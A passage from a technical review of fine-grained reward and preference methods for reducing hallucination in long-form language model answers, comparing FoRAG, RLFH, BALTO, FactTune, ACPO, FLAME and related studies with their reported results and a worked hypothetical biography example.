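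The table gives the percentage of Llama 2 7B's answers that GPT-4 judged factually consistent with the retrieved text, on 272 English and 398 Chinese questions. Before factuality training, the model scored 79.8% in English and 65.8% in Chinese.

| Unit checked | English, segment rewards | English, token rewards | Chinese, segment rewards | Chinese, token rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 84.9 | 83.8 | 75.6 | 72.4 |
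| Sentence | 87.9 | 86.0 | 80.7 | 78.1 |
| Claim | 89.0 | 87.1 | 82.2 | 78.6 |

Claim-level checking worked best in every column, although its lead over sentence-level checking with segment rewards was only three English answers and six Chinese ones. The gain from checking sentences instead of whole answers was larger. The token-level reward model did worse than the coarser one in all six comparisons. Cai and colleagues suggest that it may have overfitted. That is plausible, because the evaluator never labelled any tokens, and finer rewards add information only if someone has located the error. A score for the sentence about Varga's doctorate fixes only the combined reward of its eight words, and a model can match that total by assigning the penalty to "1931", "Prague" or "doctorate".

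A system can therefore check facts at one level of detail and assign rewards at another. For example, several later GRPO systems verify every claim but average the results into one reward for the whole answer.

Finer checking also makes it easier for people to agree. In a test on 200 Chinese examples, two rounds of human annotation matched on 69.5% of whole answers and 93.1% of sentences. GPT-4 matched the human labels on 77.0% of answers and 95.5% of sentences. High agreement on sentences is easier to reach because most sentences in this setting are consistent with their sources. However, the claim-level version took about 68% longer to train than RLHF with one reward per answer.

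### Turning statement labels into token rewards (RLFH)

*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) dropped the separate reward model. In its method, RLFH, the policy evaluates its own answers. It splits each answer into sentences and then into atomic claims, called statements, and compares each statement with retrieved Wikipedia passages. It then labels the statement correct, hedged correct, vague, hedged wrong or wrong, where "vague" means that the passages do not show whether the statement is true. The policy also rates how informative each statement is, from 1 to 5.

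Two functions turn these labels into numbers. The truthfulness reward for a statement is

$$r_{\text{truth}} = f(\text{label}) \times |g(\text{rating})|$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, f is 0.2 for correct, 0.1 for hedged correct, −1.8 for vague, −2.0 for hedged wrong and −2.2 for wrong. A rating of 4 gives g = 1. If the false date of Varga's doctorate has that rating, the penalty is 2.2, eleven times the reward for an equally informative correct statement. The penalty for a vague statement is almost as large as for a wrong one, so the policy also receives a large penalty for true statements that the passages don't mention.

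With this reward alone, a statement would be worth making only if it had at least a 92% chance of being correct. RLFH therefore adds a reward for the information in each sentence:

$$r_{\text{info}} = 1.2\,\log\big(1 + \max(-0.9,\ \textstyle\sum g)\big)$$

The sum runs over the statements in the sentence. If the logarithm is natural, one statement rated 4 adds about 0.83 to the reward, and a second adds about 0.49. With both rewards combined and every failure counted as "wrong", the first statement raises the expected total if its chance of being correct is above 57%, and the second if its chance is above 71%. The rewards thus encourage the policy to give some information, but the incentive to add details to a sentence shrinks with each statement.

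RLFH then looks for the longest sequence that a statement and its source sentence share in the same order, and puts the truthfulness reward on the token where the match ends. That token can be the wrong one. Suppose the policy rewrites a false claim as "Varga took her doctorate in 1931". Matched word by word, the longest sequence it shares with the source sentence is "took her doctorate in", so the penalty lands on "in", five words after the false date. PPO passes part of the penalty back to "1931", but also to the true words in between.

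Wen and colleagues trained on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from more than one article, and tested on other HotpotQA questions, SQuADv2 questions and FActScore's biographies. A separate 72-billion-parameter model did the scoring. The precision figures below are percentages averaged over the three test sets.

| Reward placement | Qwen2.5 7B: precision | Qwen2.5 7B: biographies answered | Llama 3.1 8B: precision | Llama 3.1 8B: biographies answered |
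|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 63.8 | 73.1 | 63.9 | 84.1 |
| Whole answer | 65.1 | 65.4 | 64.7 | 87.9 |
| Sentence | 65.5 | 63.7 | 66.9 | 92.3 |
| Statement | 66.8 | 59.3 | 68.6 | 79.1 |

Statement rewards gave the highest average precision for both models. However, the models also answered the smallest share of biography prompts with these rewards, and FActScore skips prompts that a model declines, so part of the gain may come from avoiding people the model knows little about. Llama's results on HotpotQA are stronger evidence of improvement because it answered every question, and its average number of correct facts rose from 4.6 to 6.2 while incorrect facts fell from 2.4 to 2.1.

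Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a policy that judges itself could learn to write errors and then approve them. The separate scorer's results suggest that this was not the main effect here. The choice of judge had a large effect on detail. When a fixed Qwen model judged Llama's answers, average precision was about the same (67.9%) as when Llama judged itself, but Llama's biographies contained only 6.8 correct facts, compared with 17.3 under self-judging.

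### Balancing penalties and credit (BALTO)

*BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, June 2026) addressed the missing token labels for the task of answering from supplied documents. The researchers first measured hallucination in Qwen3-8B's answers to financial questions. Hallucinated tokens made up only 2.8% of the text on average, but nearly 95% of the groups of eight sampled answers contained at least one answer with a hallucination. A whole-answer penalty would therefore fall mostly on tokens that were not hallucinated.

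BALTO's evaluator, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, extracts the claims, checks them against the documents and copies out the shortest span responsible for each error. If an answer wrongly states that revenue declined by 11.4%, the span is "11.4%". A matching procedure then finds the answer tokens that contain the span. If the evaluator cannot isolate the error, the whole claim counts as false.

With N⁻ false tokens and N⁺ tokens in supported claims, the advantages are

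$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{false token} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{token in a supported claim} \\ 0 & \text{any other token} \end{cases}$$

In the short Varga biography, "1931" gets an advantage of −1, and each of the 15 words in the two true sentences gets 1/15. If the evaluator treats the middle sentence as one claim, its other seven words get zero. The penalties and credits sum to zero. An answer with no errors gets zero for every word, so there is no reason to pad it with safe claims. These advantages replace GRPO's comparison between answers, but the rest of the update still has GRPO's form.

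The balance between credit and penalty matters because true tokens greatly outnumber false ones. If every true token received +1, the credit for the Varga biography would outweigh the penalty fifteen to one, and the model could most easily raise its reward by adding true sentences and leaving the mistake in place. If true tokens received no credit, the safest way to avoid penalties would be to write less.

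#### Models, baselines and results

The main experiments used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on three datasets: ConFiQA, where the supplied text deliberately conflicts with common knowledge; RAGTruth, which covers several types of document-based tasks; and FinLLM-Eval, which covers finance. The baselines were supervised fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward, GRPO with the share of correct claims as the reward, and FSPO.

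Li and Ng's *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) introduces FSPO and applies it to reasoning steps. The version in this comparison starts from GRPO's whole-answer advantage and flips its sign wherever it does not match a claim's label. A correct claim in a below-average answer therefore gets a positive advantage, but the size of that advantage still depends on the whole answer's score.

The results for Qwen3-8B appear below as faithfulness / informativeness. Faithfulness is the percentage of answers with no hallucinated claim. Informativeness is the percentage with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer to the same question.

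| Method | ConFiQA | RAGTruth | FinLLM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.2 / reference | 40.4 / reference | 34.6 / reference |
| DPO | 72.8 / 84.0 | 52.4 / 11.6 | 41.4 / 60.2 |
| GRPO, all-or-nothing | 92.8 / 93.5 | 89.8 / 55.6 | 90.2 / 39.1 |
| GRPO, share of correct claims | 94.5 / 95.2 | 92.0 / 73.8 | 91.7 / 51.1 |
| FSPO | 94.8 / 97.3 | 73.1 / 84.9 | 59.4 / 82.0 |
| BALTO | 97.5 / 96.2 | 98.4 / 71.1 | 92.5 / 57.9 |

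BALTO had the highest faithfulness on all three datasets, and did so again with Qwen3-4B (99.0%, 94.0% and 88.7%). But its lead over GRPO rewarded by the share of correct claims varied widely. With Qwen3-8B, BALTO led by 6.4 points on RAGTruth while giving slightly less information, and by only 0.8 points on FinLLM-Eval while giving more. Both methods check individual claims, so most of the improvement over the untrained model was possible without assigning rewards to specific tokens. BALTO had a similar advantage with Llama 3.1 8B, which was tested on two of the datasets, scoring 96.7% on RAGTruth and 76.3% on FinLLM-Eval.

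Li and colleagues multiply faithfulness by informativeness to get an overall score, the Q-Score. BALTO beats every other trained model on it, but does not always beat the untrained model. On FinLLM-Eval, Qwen3-4B scored 57.1 before training and 37.3 after BALTO, because well over half of its answers now contained fewer claims. The untrained model has an advantage because its informativeness is defined as 100% and the measure counts false claims as information too, but training clearly made the answers less detailed.

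The same Qwen evaluator produced the training labels and the test scores. In a human check of 90 examples, 81.3% of the claims it flagged were hallucinated, and it caught 92.4% of the hallucinations. In the claims it correctly flagged, 94.6% of the tokens it marked as wrong were wrong. Two other measures did not use that evaluator. Accuracy on ConFiQA, computed by a simple rule from reference answers, was 80.2% for BALTO with Qwen3-8B and 74.4% for the best baseline. DeepSeek-V3.2, used as a judge of overall quality, usually preferred BALTO's answers to those of the reinforcement learning baselines. The exception was FinLLM-Eval with Qwen3-4B, where GRPO with the share of correct claims as the reward won 57.7% of comparisons.

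#### Which parts of BALTO matter

Variants tested with Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval help separate the effect of placing penalties precisely from that of balancing them against credit for true tokens. Penalizing whole false claims instead of the shortest wrong span lowered faithfulness from 92.5% to 82.4% and informativeness from 57.9% to 46.8%. Removing the credit for true tokens lowered them to 78.2% and 36.1%. A fixed credit of 1 raised informativeness to 77.4% but cut faithfulness to 49.6%, as expected if the credit far outweighs the penalties. These results are consistent with FoRAG's in suggesting that token rewards can help when the evaluator marks the tokens, but that the rewards also need suitable sizes.

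Labelling errors can undo the benefit. Dropping 20% of the false-token labels at random lowered faithfulness to 87.5%, and relabelling 20% of the true tokens as false lowered it to 76.5%. The second test is much harsher because true tokens are far more common, so the same percentage creates many more wrong labels.

The paper also proves that, under simplifying assumptions, BALTO's token weighting gives a less noisy gradient than a whole-answer reward whenever

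$$4\,\mathbb{E}\big[(N^-)^2\big] < T$$

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. This guarantee is narrower than it may appear. If 2.8% of tokens are false, it covers answers of up to about 320 tokens, since the left side grows with the square of the length. In the actual training runs on RAGTruth, BALTO's gradients were on average less than a seventh the size of those of the whole-answer methods, though smaller advantages alone would account for some of that.

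Locating the errors adds only an estimated 1% to training time when the evaluator is already checking claims. A larger limitation is that every experiment supplied reference documents. For biographies written from memory, the evaluator would have to retrieve evidence itself.

### Uncertain verdicts and facts in the reasoning (FARCA)

*FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026) combined token-level rewards with an estimate of how much to trust each factuality verdict. It checks facts in the reasoning a model writes before a short answer, not in a long final answer, so its results are only indirect evidence about long-form text such as biographies or explanations.

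GPT-4o extracts atomic claims from the reasoning and records the words each one came from. A smaller model scores each claim against the evidence, from −1 for contradicted to +1 for supported. FARCA then removes the most relevant evidence sentence and repeats the check. If the score hardly changes, the verdict probably did not rest on that evidence, and it receives a low weight w. The new advantage for the claim's tokens is

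$$\bar{A} = (1-w)\,A + w\,r\,|A|$$

where A is the whole response's GRPO advantage and r the claim's score. Suppose that a response has an advantage of −0.5 and contains a claim with r = 0.8. With w = 0.75, the claim's advantage becomes +0.175, so training reinforces it despite the poor response around it. With w = 0.25, it stays negative, at −0.275.

Qwen2.5-3B averaged 25.4 across four hallucination benchmarks when trained with FARCA, compared with 23.2 when trained with ordinary GRPO. Spreading each sentence's average advantage over all its tokens reduced FARCA's score to 24.4, as did treating every verdict as fully reliable.

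## Preference pairs ranked by claim accuracy (FactTune)

BALTO's token rewards depend on an evaluator that can find the exact words of an error. FactTune, which Tian and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only a score for each claim. It averages those scores to decide which of two answers is more accurate, then trains on the whole answers with ordinary DPO. The recipe involves no human labelling:

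1. Sample n answers to each prompt from a language model.
2. Have GPT-3.5 split each answer into atomic claims.
3. Give each claim a truthfulness score between 0 and 1.
4. Average the scores over the answer's claims.
5. Compare every two answers to the same prompt, mark the one with the higher average as preferred, and drop ties.
6. Fine-tune the model on all the sampled answers, good and bad, and then run DPO on the pairs.

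Sampling n responses for each of m prompts gives m × n(n − 1)/2 pairs, minus the ties. Tian and colleagues used ten biographies for each of 288 people, which makes 12,960 comparisons.

Suppose that two of the ten biographies of Ilona Varga make the following claims, and that the evaluator labels all of them correctly.

| Biography A | Score | Biography B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varga was a botanist | 1 | Varga was a botanist | 1 |
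| She took her doctorate in Vienna | 0 | She grew up in Szeged | 1 |
| She won the Kossuth Prize | 0 | She took her doctorate in 1927 | 1 |
| **Average** | **0.33** | **Average** | **1.00** |

B becomes the preferred answer and A the rejected one. DPO receives only the ranking, so this pair counts as much as one with averages of 0.70 and 0.69, whose order may be due to labelling noise.

A single pair can't separate A's true claim from its false ones. But over all 45 pairs for Varga, biographies that mention the prize will lose more often than those that don't, so training discourages that claim more than the true ones. The method therefore needs several varied answers to each prompt. Mask-DPO, a later method that hides misleading sentences within each pair, uses FactTune as a baseline.

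### Scoring claims against Wikipedia

The reference-based version, FactTune-FS, takes its scores from FActScore, with a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. An answer's average score is therefore its factual precision. It needs a good reference text for every training prompt, so Tian and colleagues chose only people and medical conditions with Wikipedia pages. They note that such texts may not exist in niche fields. The trained model does not need the references because it writes its answers from memory.

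### Scoring claims by the model's agreement with itself

The reference-free version replaces Wikipedia with the model's own confidence. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, and a language model answers that question 20 times. If the answers mostly agree, the claim gets a high score.

The question has to be specific. "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" should become "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" If the question were "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", the model might split its answers between "cello" and "basketball", and its measured confidence would be low even if it always answered "cello" when asked about the instrument.

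A simple rule puts two answers in the same group if they contain the same words, apart from common ones such as "the". If p₁, …, p_k are the shares of the 20 answers in each group, the claim's score is one of

$$\text{max confidence} = \max_i p_i, \qquad \text{expected confidence} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i^2$$

Both formulas assume that the model is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with probability p are correct a fraction p of the time. Suppose the model gives 1955 as Ma's birth year 70% of the time and 1953 the other 30%. If it is calibrated, max confidence is the chance that its most common answer, 1955, is right, which is 0.7. Expected confidence is the chance that a randomly sampled answer is right, which is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

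Applied to the two Varga biographies, with invented samples, the method gives these scores:

| Claim | Sampled answers | Max confidence | Expected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: botanist | botanist 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A: doctorate in Vienna | Prague 14, Vienna 6 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| A: won the Kossuth Prize | Kossuth Prize 19, State Prize 1 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| **Average for A** | | **0.88** | **0.83** |
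| B: botanist | botanist 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B: grew up in Szeged | Szeged 10, Budapest 6, Pécs 4 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| B: doctorate in 1927 | 1927 9, 1926 6, 1928 5 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| **Average for B** | | **0.65** | **0.58** |

The preference is now reversed, so training would favour the biography with two false claims. The false claim about the prize scores well because the model's samples consistently repeat it. The Vienna claim also gets a fairly high score, even though most samples name Prague, because the formulas measure how much the samples agree with each other and never compare them with the claim.

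Tian and colleagues designed the score this way to encourage the model to write about matters on which it is likely to be right, whatever it wrote in one sample. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), which filters fine-tuning data by what the model knows, also turns claims into questions, but then checks whether each sampled answer supports the original claim. That check would lower the score for Vienna but not for the prize.

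Two scoring choices affected precision on biographies. When Tian and colleagues resampled only the names and other entities in each answer, precision was 74.2%, compared with 81.9% when they asked full questions (both with Llama 1 and max confidence). In the November 2023 preprint, which used a smaller dataset, using GPT-3.5 to group the sampled answers by meaning gave 79.4%, compared with 84.0% for matching words. They suspect that word matching always errs in the same direction, which leaves the ranking of answers largely intact, while GPT-3.5 errs in both directions.

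### Results on biographies and medical questions

The medical training set covered 150 conditions, with six questions per condition and six answers per question. The test sets covered 125 people and 100 conditions not used in training. Tian and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2 and scored their answers with FActScore. The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect facts per answer. A fact counts as correct if the evaluator found it supported and, for medical answers, relevant to the question. Precision is averaged over answers, so it differs slightly from the value calculated from the average counts.

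| Model and training | Biographies: correct / incorrect | Precision | Medical: correct / incorrect | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, fine-tuning only | 13.5 / 6.5 | 69.6% | 10.0 / 6.9 | 60.0% |
| Llama 1, reference-based | 14.5 / 3.7 | 81.2% | 12.6 / 4.2 | 74.6% |
| Llama 1, max confidence | 9.7 / 2.4 | 81.9% | 11.5 / 5.6 | 66.8% |
| Llama 1, expected confidence | 10.8 / 3.3 | 79.0% | 11.5 / 6.6 | 64.1% |
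| Llama 2, fine-tuning only | 13.5 / 6.5 | 68.7% | 10.7 / 6.2 | 62.7% |
| Llama 2, reference-based | 19.3 / 2.8 | 88.0% | 13.3 / 3.0 | 80.9% |
| Llama 2, max confidence | 11.7 / 3.5 | 78.3% | 12.9 / 5.3 | 70.6% |
| Llama 2, expected confidence | 12.7 / 3.7 | 79.7% | 12.8 / 5.2 | 71.0% |

Reference-based training added correct facts and removed incorrect ones in all four comparisons. Confidence-based training did the same on medical questions, with smaller gains, but on biographies it mostly made the models generate fewer facts. Training Llama 1 with max confidence removed 3.8 correct and 4.1 incorrect facts per biography. A model's confidence is probably highest for basic facts about a person, so averaging confidence across facts favours shorter and safer biographies.

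The researchers took all the confidence samples from Llama 1, even when training Llama 2. The Llama 2 results therefore show that a related model's confidence can be useful, but they are only indirect evidence about whether a model can learn from its own confidence.

Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had already trained on human preferences, averaged 77.4% precision on biographies and 61.9% on medical questions, so its error rates were 22.6% and 38.1%. Plain Llama 2 with reference-based training had error rates 47% and 50% lower than Llama-2-Chat's. The abstract gives 53% for biographies, which does not match the results table. Applying FactTune to Llama-2-Chat helped less. The reference-based version raised precision to 82.1% on biographies and 66.7% on medical questions, and the max confidence version raised it to 79.5% and 62.7%.

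Training on one dataset also helped a little on the other. Llama-2-Chat reached 63.5% on medical questions after training on biographies, and 79.6% on biographies after training on medical questions. But both datasets involve writing short factual paragraphs, and in later tests, biography-trained models failed on less similar tasks.

Because FActScore provided both the training signal and the test score, Tian and colleagues also asked people to check 25 answers from each of two Llama 1 models. These human checks found that reference-based training raised accuracy on biographies from 58.2% to 84.6%, about the same gain as FActScore measured. On medical questions, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 83.8%, a gain of 18 points compared with 27 under FActScore. The checkers used the same Wikipedia articles as FActScore, so their results test how well it judges claims against those articles, but not whether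 the articles are reliable.

The reference-based model's gains came with less fluent writing. GPT-4 judged it more fluent than the fine-tuned baseline in only 33% of 100 comparisons, while preferring the max-confidence model in 75%. The reference-based model also still made serious errors. Its sample biography of Greta Gerwig mentions a Best Actress nomination for *Lady Bird*, a film Gerwig directed but did not act in.

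### How often models agree on a wrong answer

Confidence scores can only catch errors that vary from sample to sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how many errors stay the same. They asked nine Qwen and Llama models short science and trivia questions, taking each model's most likely answer and 15 random samples. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning. As models grew larger, other errors became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Checking for agreement between samples therefore misses a larger share of the errors in larger models.

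Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy, which is low when sampled answers agree in meaning and high when they scatter. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a correct answer gets a better score than a wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied across samples, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The low scores are partly due to the definition, since the researchers selected these errors because the answers agreed. But asking the model whether its answer was true also worked less well on self-consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75, compared with 0.67 to 0.85 on errors that varied.

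Different models seldom share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the same wrong answer to only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Adding a classifier that uses a second model's internal activations improved detection in every setting, so a developer without reference texts would probably do better to check a model's claims with a different model.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested a variant in *Self-Alignment for Factuality* that gives more direct evidence about training than detection results do. They sampled short answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group as the preferred answers for DPO. The share of truthful answers rose from 30.4% to 33.3% for the original LLaMA 7B but fell from 50.4% to 44.4% for Llama 2 7B. The fall may be partly because Llama 2 became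 more willing to answer, since the benchmark counts "I have no comment" as truthful. Even so, rewarding the most common answer is risky when that answer is a misconception.

### Asking the model whether each claim is true (Self-Alignment for Factuality)

Zhang and colleagues' main method keeps most of FactTune's recipe but replaces the repeated sampling with a direct question. GPT-3.5 extracts the claims and writes a question for each. The model then receives the question, with the claim as a proposed answer, and chooses between "True" and "False". The probability it gives to "True" is the claim's score. Because this score depends on the claim itself, a model that would answer that Varga studied in Prague can give a low score to the claim that Varga studied in Vienna.

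The researchers sampled 30 biographies per person and ranked them by average score. For Llama 2, they paired each of the top 15 with each of the bottom 15 and marked the higher-ranked biography as preferred, giving up to 225 pairs per person.

The models were overconfident judges, so Zhang and colleagues trained the judge separately, in a step they call self-knowledge tuning. They collected about 82,000 questions from Wikipedia and the BIG-bench benchmark, sampled 30 answers to each, and labelled the answers by comparing them with the known correct ones. They kept duplicates so that each answer would appear in the training data as often as the model gives it. The method uses no reference texts for the biographies, but they trained the judge on about 2.5 million examples whose labels come from outside the model.

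Tuning improved the judge, but it remained weak on some subjects. Its AUROC for telling correct from incorrect options rose from 0.80 to 0.85 on common-sense questions. The untuned model was hardly better than chance on medical exam questions and TruthfulQA, and tuning raised its AUROC there from 0.53 to 0.60 and from 0.51 to 0.59, respectively.

The table gives the biography results for 100 test people, scored by FActScore. The training set contained only 50 people.

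| Training | LLaMA 7B: correct / incorrect | Precision | Llama 2 7B: correct / incorrect | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 / 16.9 | 30.7% | 8.8 / 12.7 | 40.5% |
| FactTune, max confidence | 11.0 / 21.3 | 30.9% | 12.6 / 16.2 | 42.7% |
| Self-evaluation, untuned judge | 6.2 / 13.2 | 31.3% | 8.5 / 11.2 | 42.7% |
| Self-evaluation, tuned judge | 8.5 / 13.5 | 38.3% | 12.1 / 14.4 | 46.5% |

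With the untuned judge, self-evaluation did about as well as FactTune on precision. Most of the improvement came from tuning the judge, which relied on outside labels. For Llama 2, precision rose because the biographies became longer and gained more correct facts than incorrect ones, but the number of errors per biography also rose. Zhang and colleagues think FactTune may have done worse here than in its original results because of the small number of training prompts.

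They also examined 100 of the tuned Llama 2 model's remaining false answers on TruthfulQA. Some repeated superstitions, such as that black cats bring bad luck. Others accepted a false premise, such as the claim that Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent paper had confirmed a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. The researchers suggest that the model learned such errors from its pre-training text, in which case it may well treat them as true.

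### Ranking answers by facts that recur (ACPO)

Both of these methods use GPT-3.5 to extract claims and write questions. Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization (ACPO) does without it. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, build each training pair as follows:

1. Sample 30 answers to a question and split them into sentences, treating each sentence as one fact.
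2. Use a small embedding model to turn each sentence into a vector, and cluster sentences with similar vectors.
3. Give a sentence +1 if its cluster contains at least two sentences and −1 if it stands alone.
4. Add up the scores in each answer, and pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one for DPO.

An answer with seven recurring sentences and two isolated ones scores 5. Because the score is a sum, a longer answer can score higher than a shorter one if most of its sentences recur.

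ACPO took 3.3 seconds to build a pair, compared with 1,376 seconds when GPT-4 extracted and verified the facts. But its test of agreement is crude, because one similar sentence elsewhere in the 30 answers is enough to earn a point. Sentence embeddings can also be close when a single detail differs, so "She took her doctorate in Vienna" and "She took her doctorate in Prague" might be clustered together and count as agreeing.

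Chen and colleagues trained Phi-3 Mini, which has about 4 billion parameters, and Llama 3 8B on 2,097 questions from LongFact, a set of prompts on many topics. They tested the models on other LongFact questions and on biographies (BioGen). The baseline was FactAlign, a supervised method that trains on claim labels checked against Wikipedia. The table shows factual precision according to FActScore, followed by the average number of claims per answer.

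| Model and test | Untrained | FactAlign | ACPO | ACPO's lead over FactAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, LongFact | 79.8 / 121 | 83.3 / 120 | 82.1 / 144 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3, BioGen | 55.9 / 61 | 57.1 / 57 | 58.0 / 68 | +0.9 |
| Phi-3, LongFact | 78.0 / 90 | 81.2 / 114 | 84.6 / 71 | +3.4 |
| Phi-3, BioGen | 41.7 / 88 | 47.1 / 101 | 51.8 / 67 | +4.7 |

Chen and colleagues report an average lead of 1.95 points in their abstract. Some of that lead arose because ACPO always used the most likely next token, while FactAlign sampled with some randomness. When all models used the most likely token, the average lead fell to 1.2 points.

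Most of ACPO's lead also comes from Phi-3, whose answers contained at least a third fewer claims with ACPO than with FactAlign. Multiplying precision by the number of claims gives roughly 35 supported claims per Phi-3 biography for ACPO and 48 for FactAlign. For Llama 3, ACPO gave more supported claims than FactAlign on both tests, but the differences in precision were small. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models to calibration. Phi-3's sampled answers agreed with each other less than Llama 3's did, with three isolated clusters for every recurring one, compared with 1.8 for Llama 3. The preferred answers in Phi-3's training pairs therefore tended to be shorter, because shorter answers contained fewer isolated sentences to penalize.

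Shorter answers alone do not explain the gain. When the researchers always preferred the shortest answer, Phi-3's biographies shrank to about 11 claims, but precision was only 42.8%. Removing the penalty for isolated sentences gave 46.9% precision and about 100 claims.

Consistency can rise while accuracy falls, as happened in a second round of training. Starting from the trained Phi-3, Chen and colleagues sampled new answers, built new pairs and ran ACPO again. The model's average consistency score, the measure used for training, rose from 1.27 to 2.30, but its FActScore precision on biographies fell from 51.8% to 48.2%. They attribute the drop to overfitting to the LongFact questions, since the first round had already run for 25 epochs.

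Chen and colleagues did not compare ACPO with FactTune or Self-Alignment for Factuality. They estimated that FactTune would need two million GPT-3.5 calls on LongFact, and they could not find code for Self-Alignment for Factuality. Amatya and colleagues compared five methods in 2026, but FactTune and ACPO were not among them.

Several methods from 2026 still use the model's confidence but combine it with outside evidence. *FAITH* (2026) estimates uncertainty from repeated answers and semantic entropy. It also adds a reward for correctness and a retrieval model that corrects the output. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence in each claim and match that confidence to labels checked against external knowledge. *Stick to What You Know* also includes a method that removes the model's own claims from its training data when outside evidence does not support them.

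## Factuality pairs within general assistant training (FLAME)

FactTune and its successors train a model for one or two kinds of writing, such as biographies. A general assistant also has to write stories and give advice. Lin and colleagues designed FLAME (factuality-aware alignment) to make such an assistant more accurate without making it less helpful. It adds factuality training to both stages of ordinary assistant training, supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

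### Accurate training answers can make a model less accurate

The design follows from the pilot study on biographies. Fine-tuning on biographies that Llama 2 7B had written with retrieved Wikipedia passages in its prompt gave a factual precision about two points lower than fine-tuning on biographies it had written from memory, even though the retrieved passages had raised the precision of the biographies themselves from 39.1% to 55.4%.

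That gap is small, but DPO widened it. Training the model to prefer the retrieval-backed biographies raised false facts per biography from 23.7 to 34.9. Lin and colleagues attribute this to facts the model did not know.

Experiments on short questions show more directly what unfamiliar facts do. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on questions such as where a place is located. They first sampled 170 answers to each question and called a fact unknown if none was right. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Once it had learned them, it did worse on test questions, and a simple linear formula fitted the results well:

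$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here k is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned, and u is the same share for unknown facts. After fully learning a training set of known facts, the model should score about 44%, compared with about 36% if half the facts were unknown. The damage came late in training. When the researchers stopped at the best point, a model trained only on unknown facts still answered 95.6% of the questions it had reliably known before. After it had memorized the whole training set, it answered only 55.8% of them.

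Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied the effect of training on questions the model could not already answer. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on trivia in three ways. When the target for every question was the correct answer, the model invented answers to unfamiliar test questions. When the target for unfamiliar training questions was "I don't know", it gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" targets were assigned at random, its refusals no longer depended on familiarity. The targets for unfamiliar prompts thus teach the model how to respond when it lacks knowledge, so training on detailed biographies of obscure people teaches it to write such biographies even without the knowledge to support them.

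*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) suggests a second mechanism. Kaplan and colleagues taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B up to a million invented places and their countries. Accuracy on real places the model had known fell by as much as 39 points when the invented names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), but by at most 4 when the names were random identifiers. If the model were only learning to answer without knowledge, both sets should have reduced accuracy by similar amounts. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things. This is compatible with the trivia results, which concern things the model never knew, and a long biography could suffer from both problems.

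The same study proposes penalizing the model for drifting from the outputs of an early snapshot of itself. In a test with real facts, the penalty cut the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new ones. On 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, the drop from peak accuracy shrank from 7.4 points to 1.7. Other methods change the data. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (2025) filters out unfamiliar examples, while *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) adds a few known facts late in training.

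### How FLAME builds its training data

FLAME avoids training the model on unfamiliar facts by using the model's own answers wherever accuracy matters. Lin and colleagues applied it to Llama 2 70B and compared it with a standard recipe. The standard recipe first trains the model on 3,200 prompts with human answers. The model then writes four answers to each of about 20,000 further prompts and scores its own answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Finally, DPO trains it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to each prompt over the lowest-scoring one.

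FLAME changes this as follows:

1. The model from standard fine-tuning sorts the 3,200 prompts by whether an answer needs factual knowledge from Wikipedia. It labelled 1,013 as fact-seeking.
2. For those prompts, the fine-tuning targets are ten answers sampled from the pre-trained model, which sees five similar prompts with human answers as examples. The other 2,187 prompts keep their human answers.
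3. The newly fine-tuned model writes and scores four answers to each further prompt, as in the standard recipe. This gives 18,603 helpfulness pairs.
4. For fact-seeking prompts, an evaluator also scores the same four answers by factual precision, using ten Wikipedia passages per prompt. The most and least precise answers form a factuality pair, unless their helpfulness scores differ by more than 0.5. This gives 4,211 pairs.
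5. DPO trains on both kinds of pair, sampling uniformly between them.

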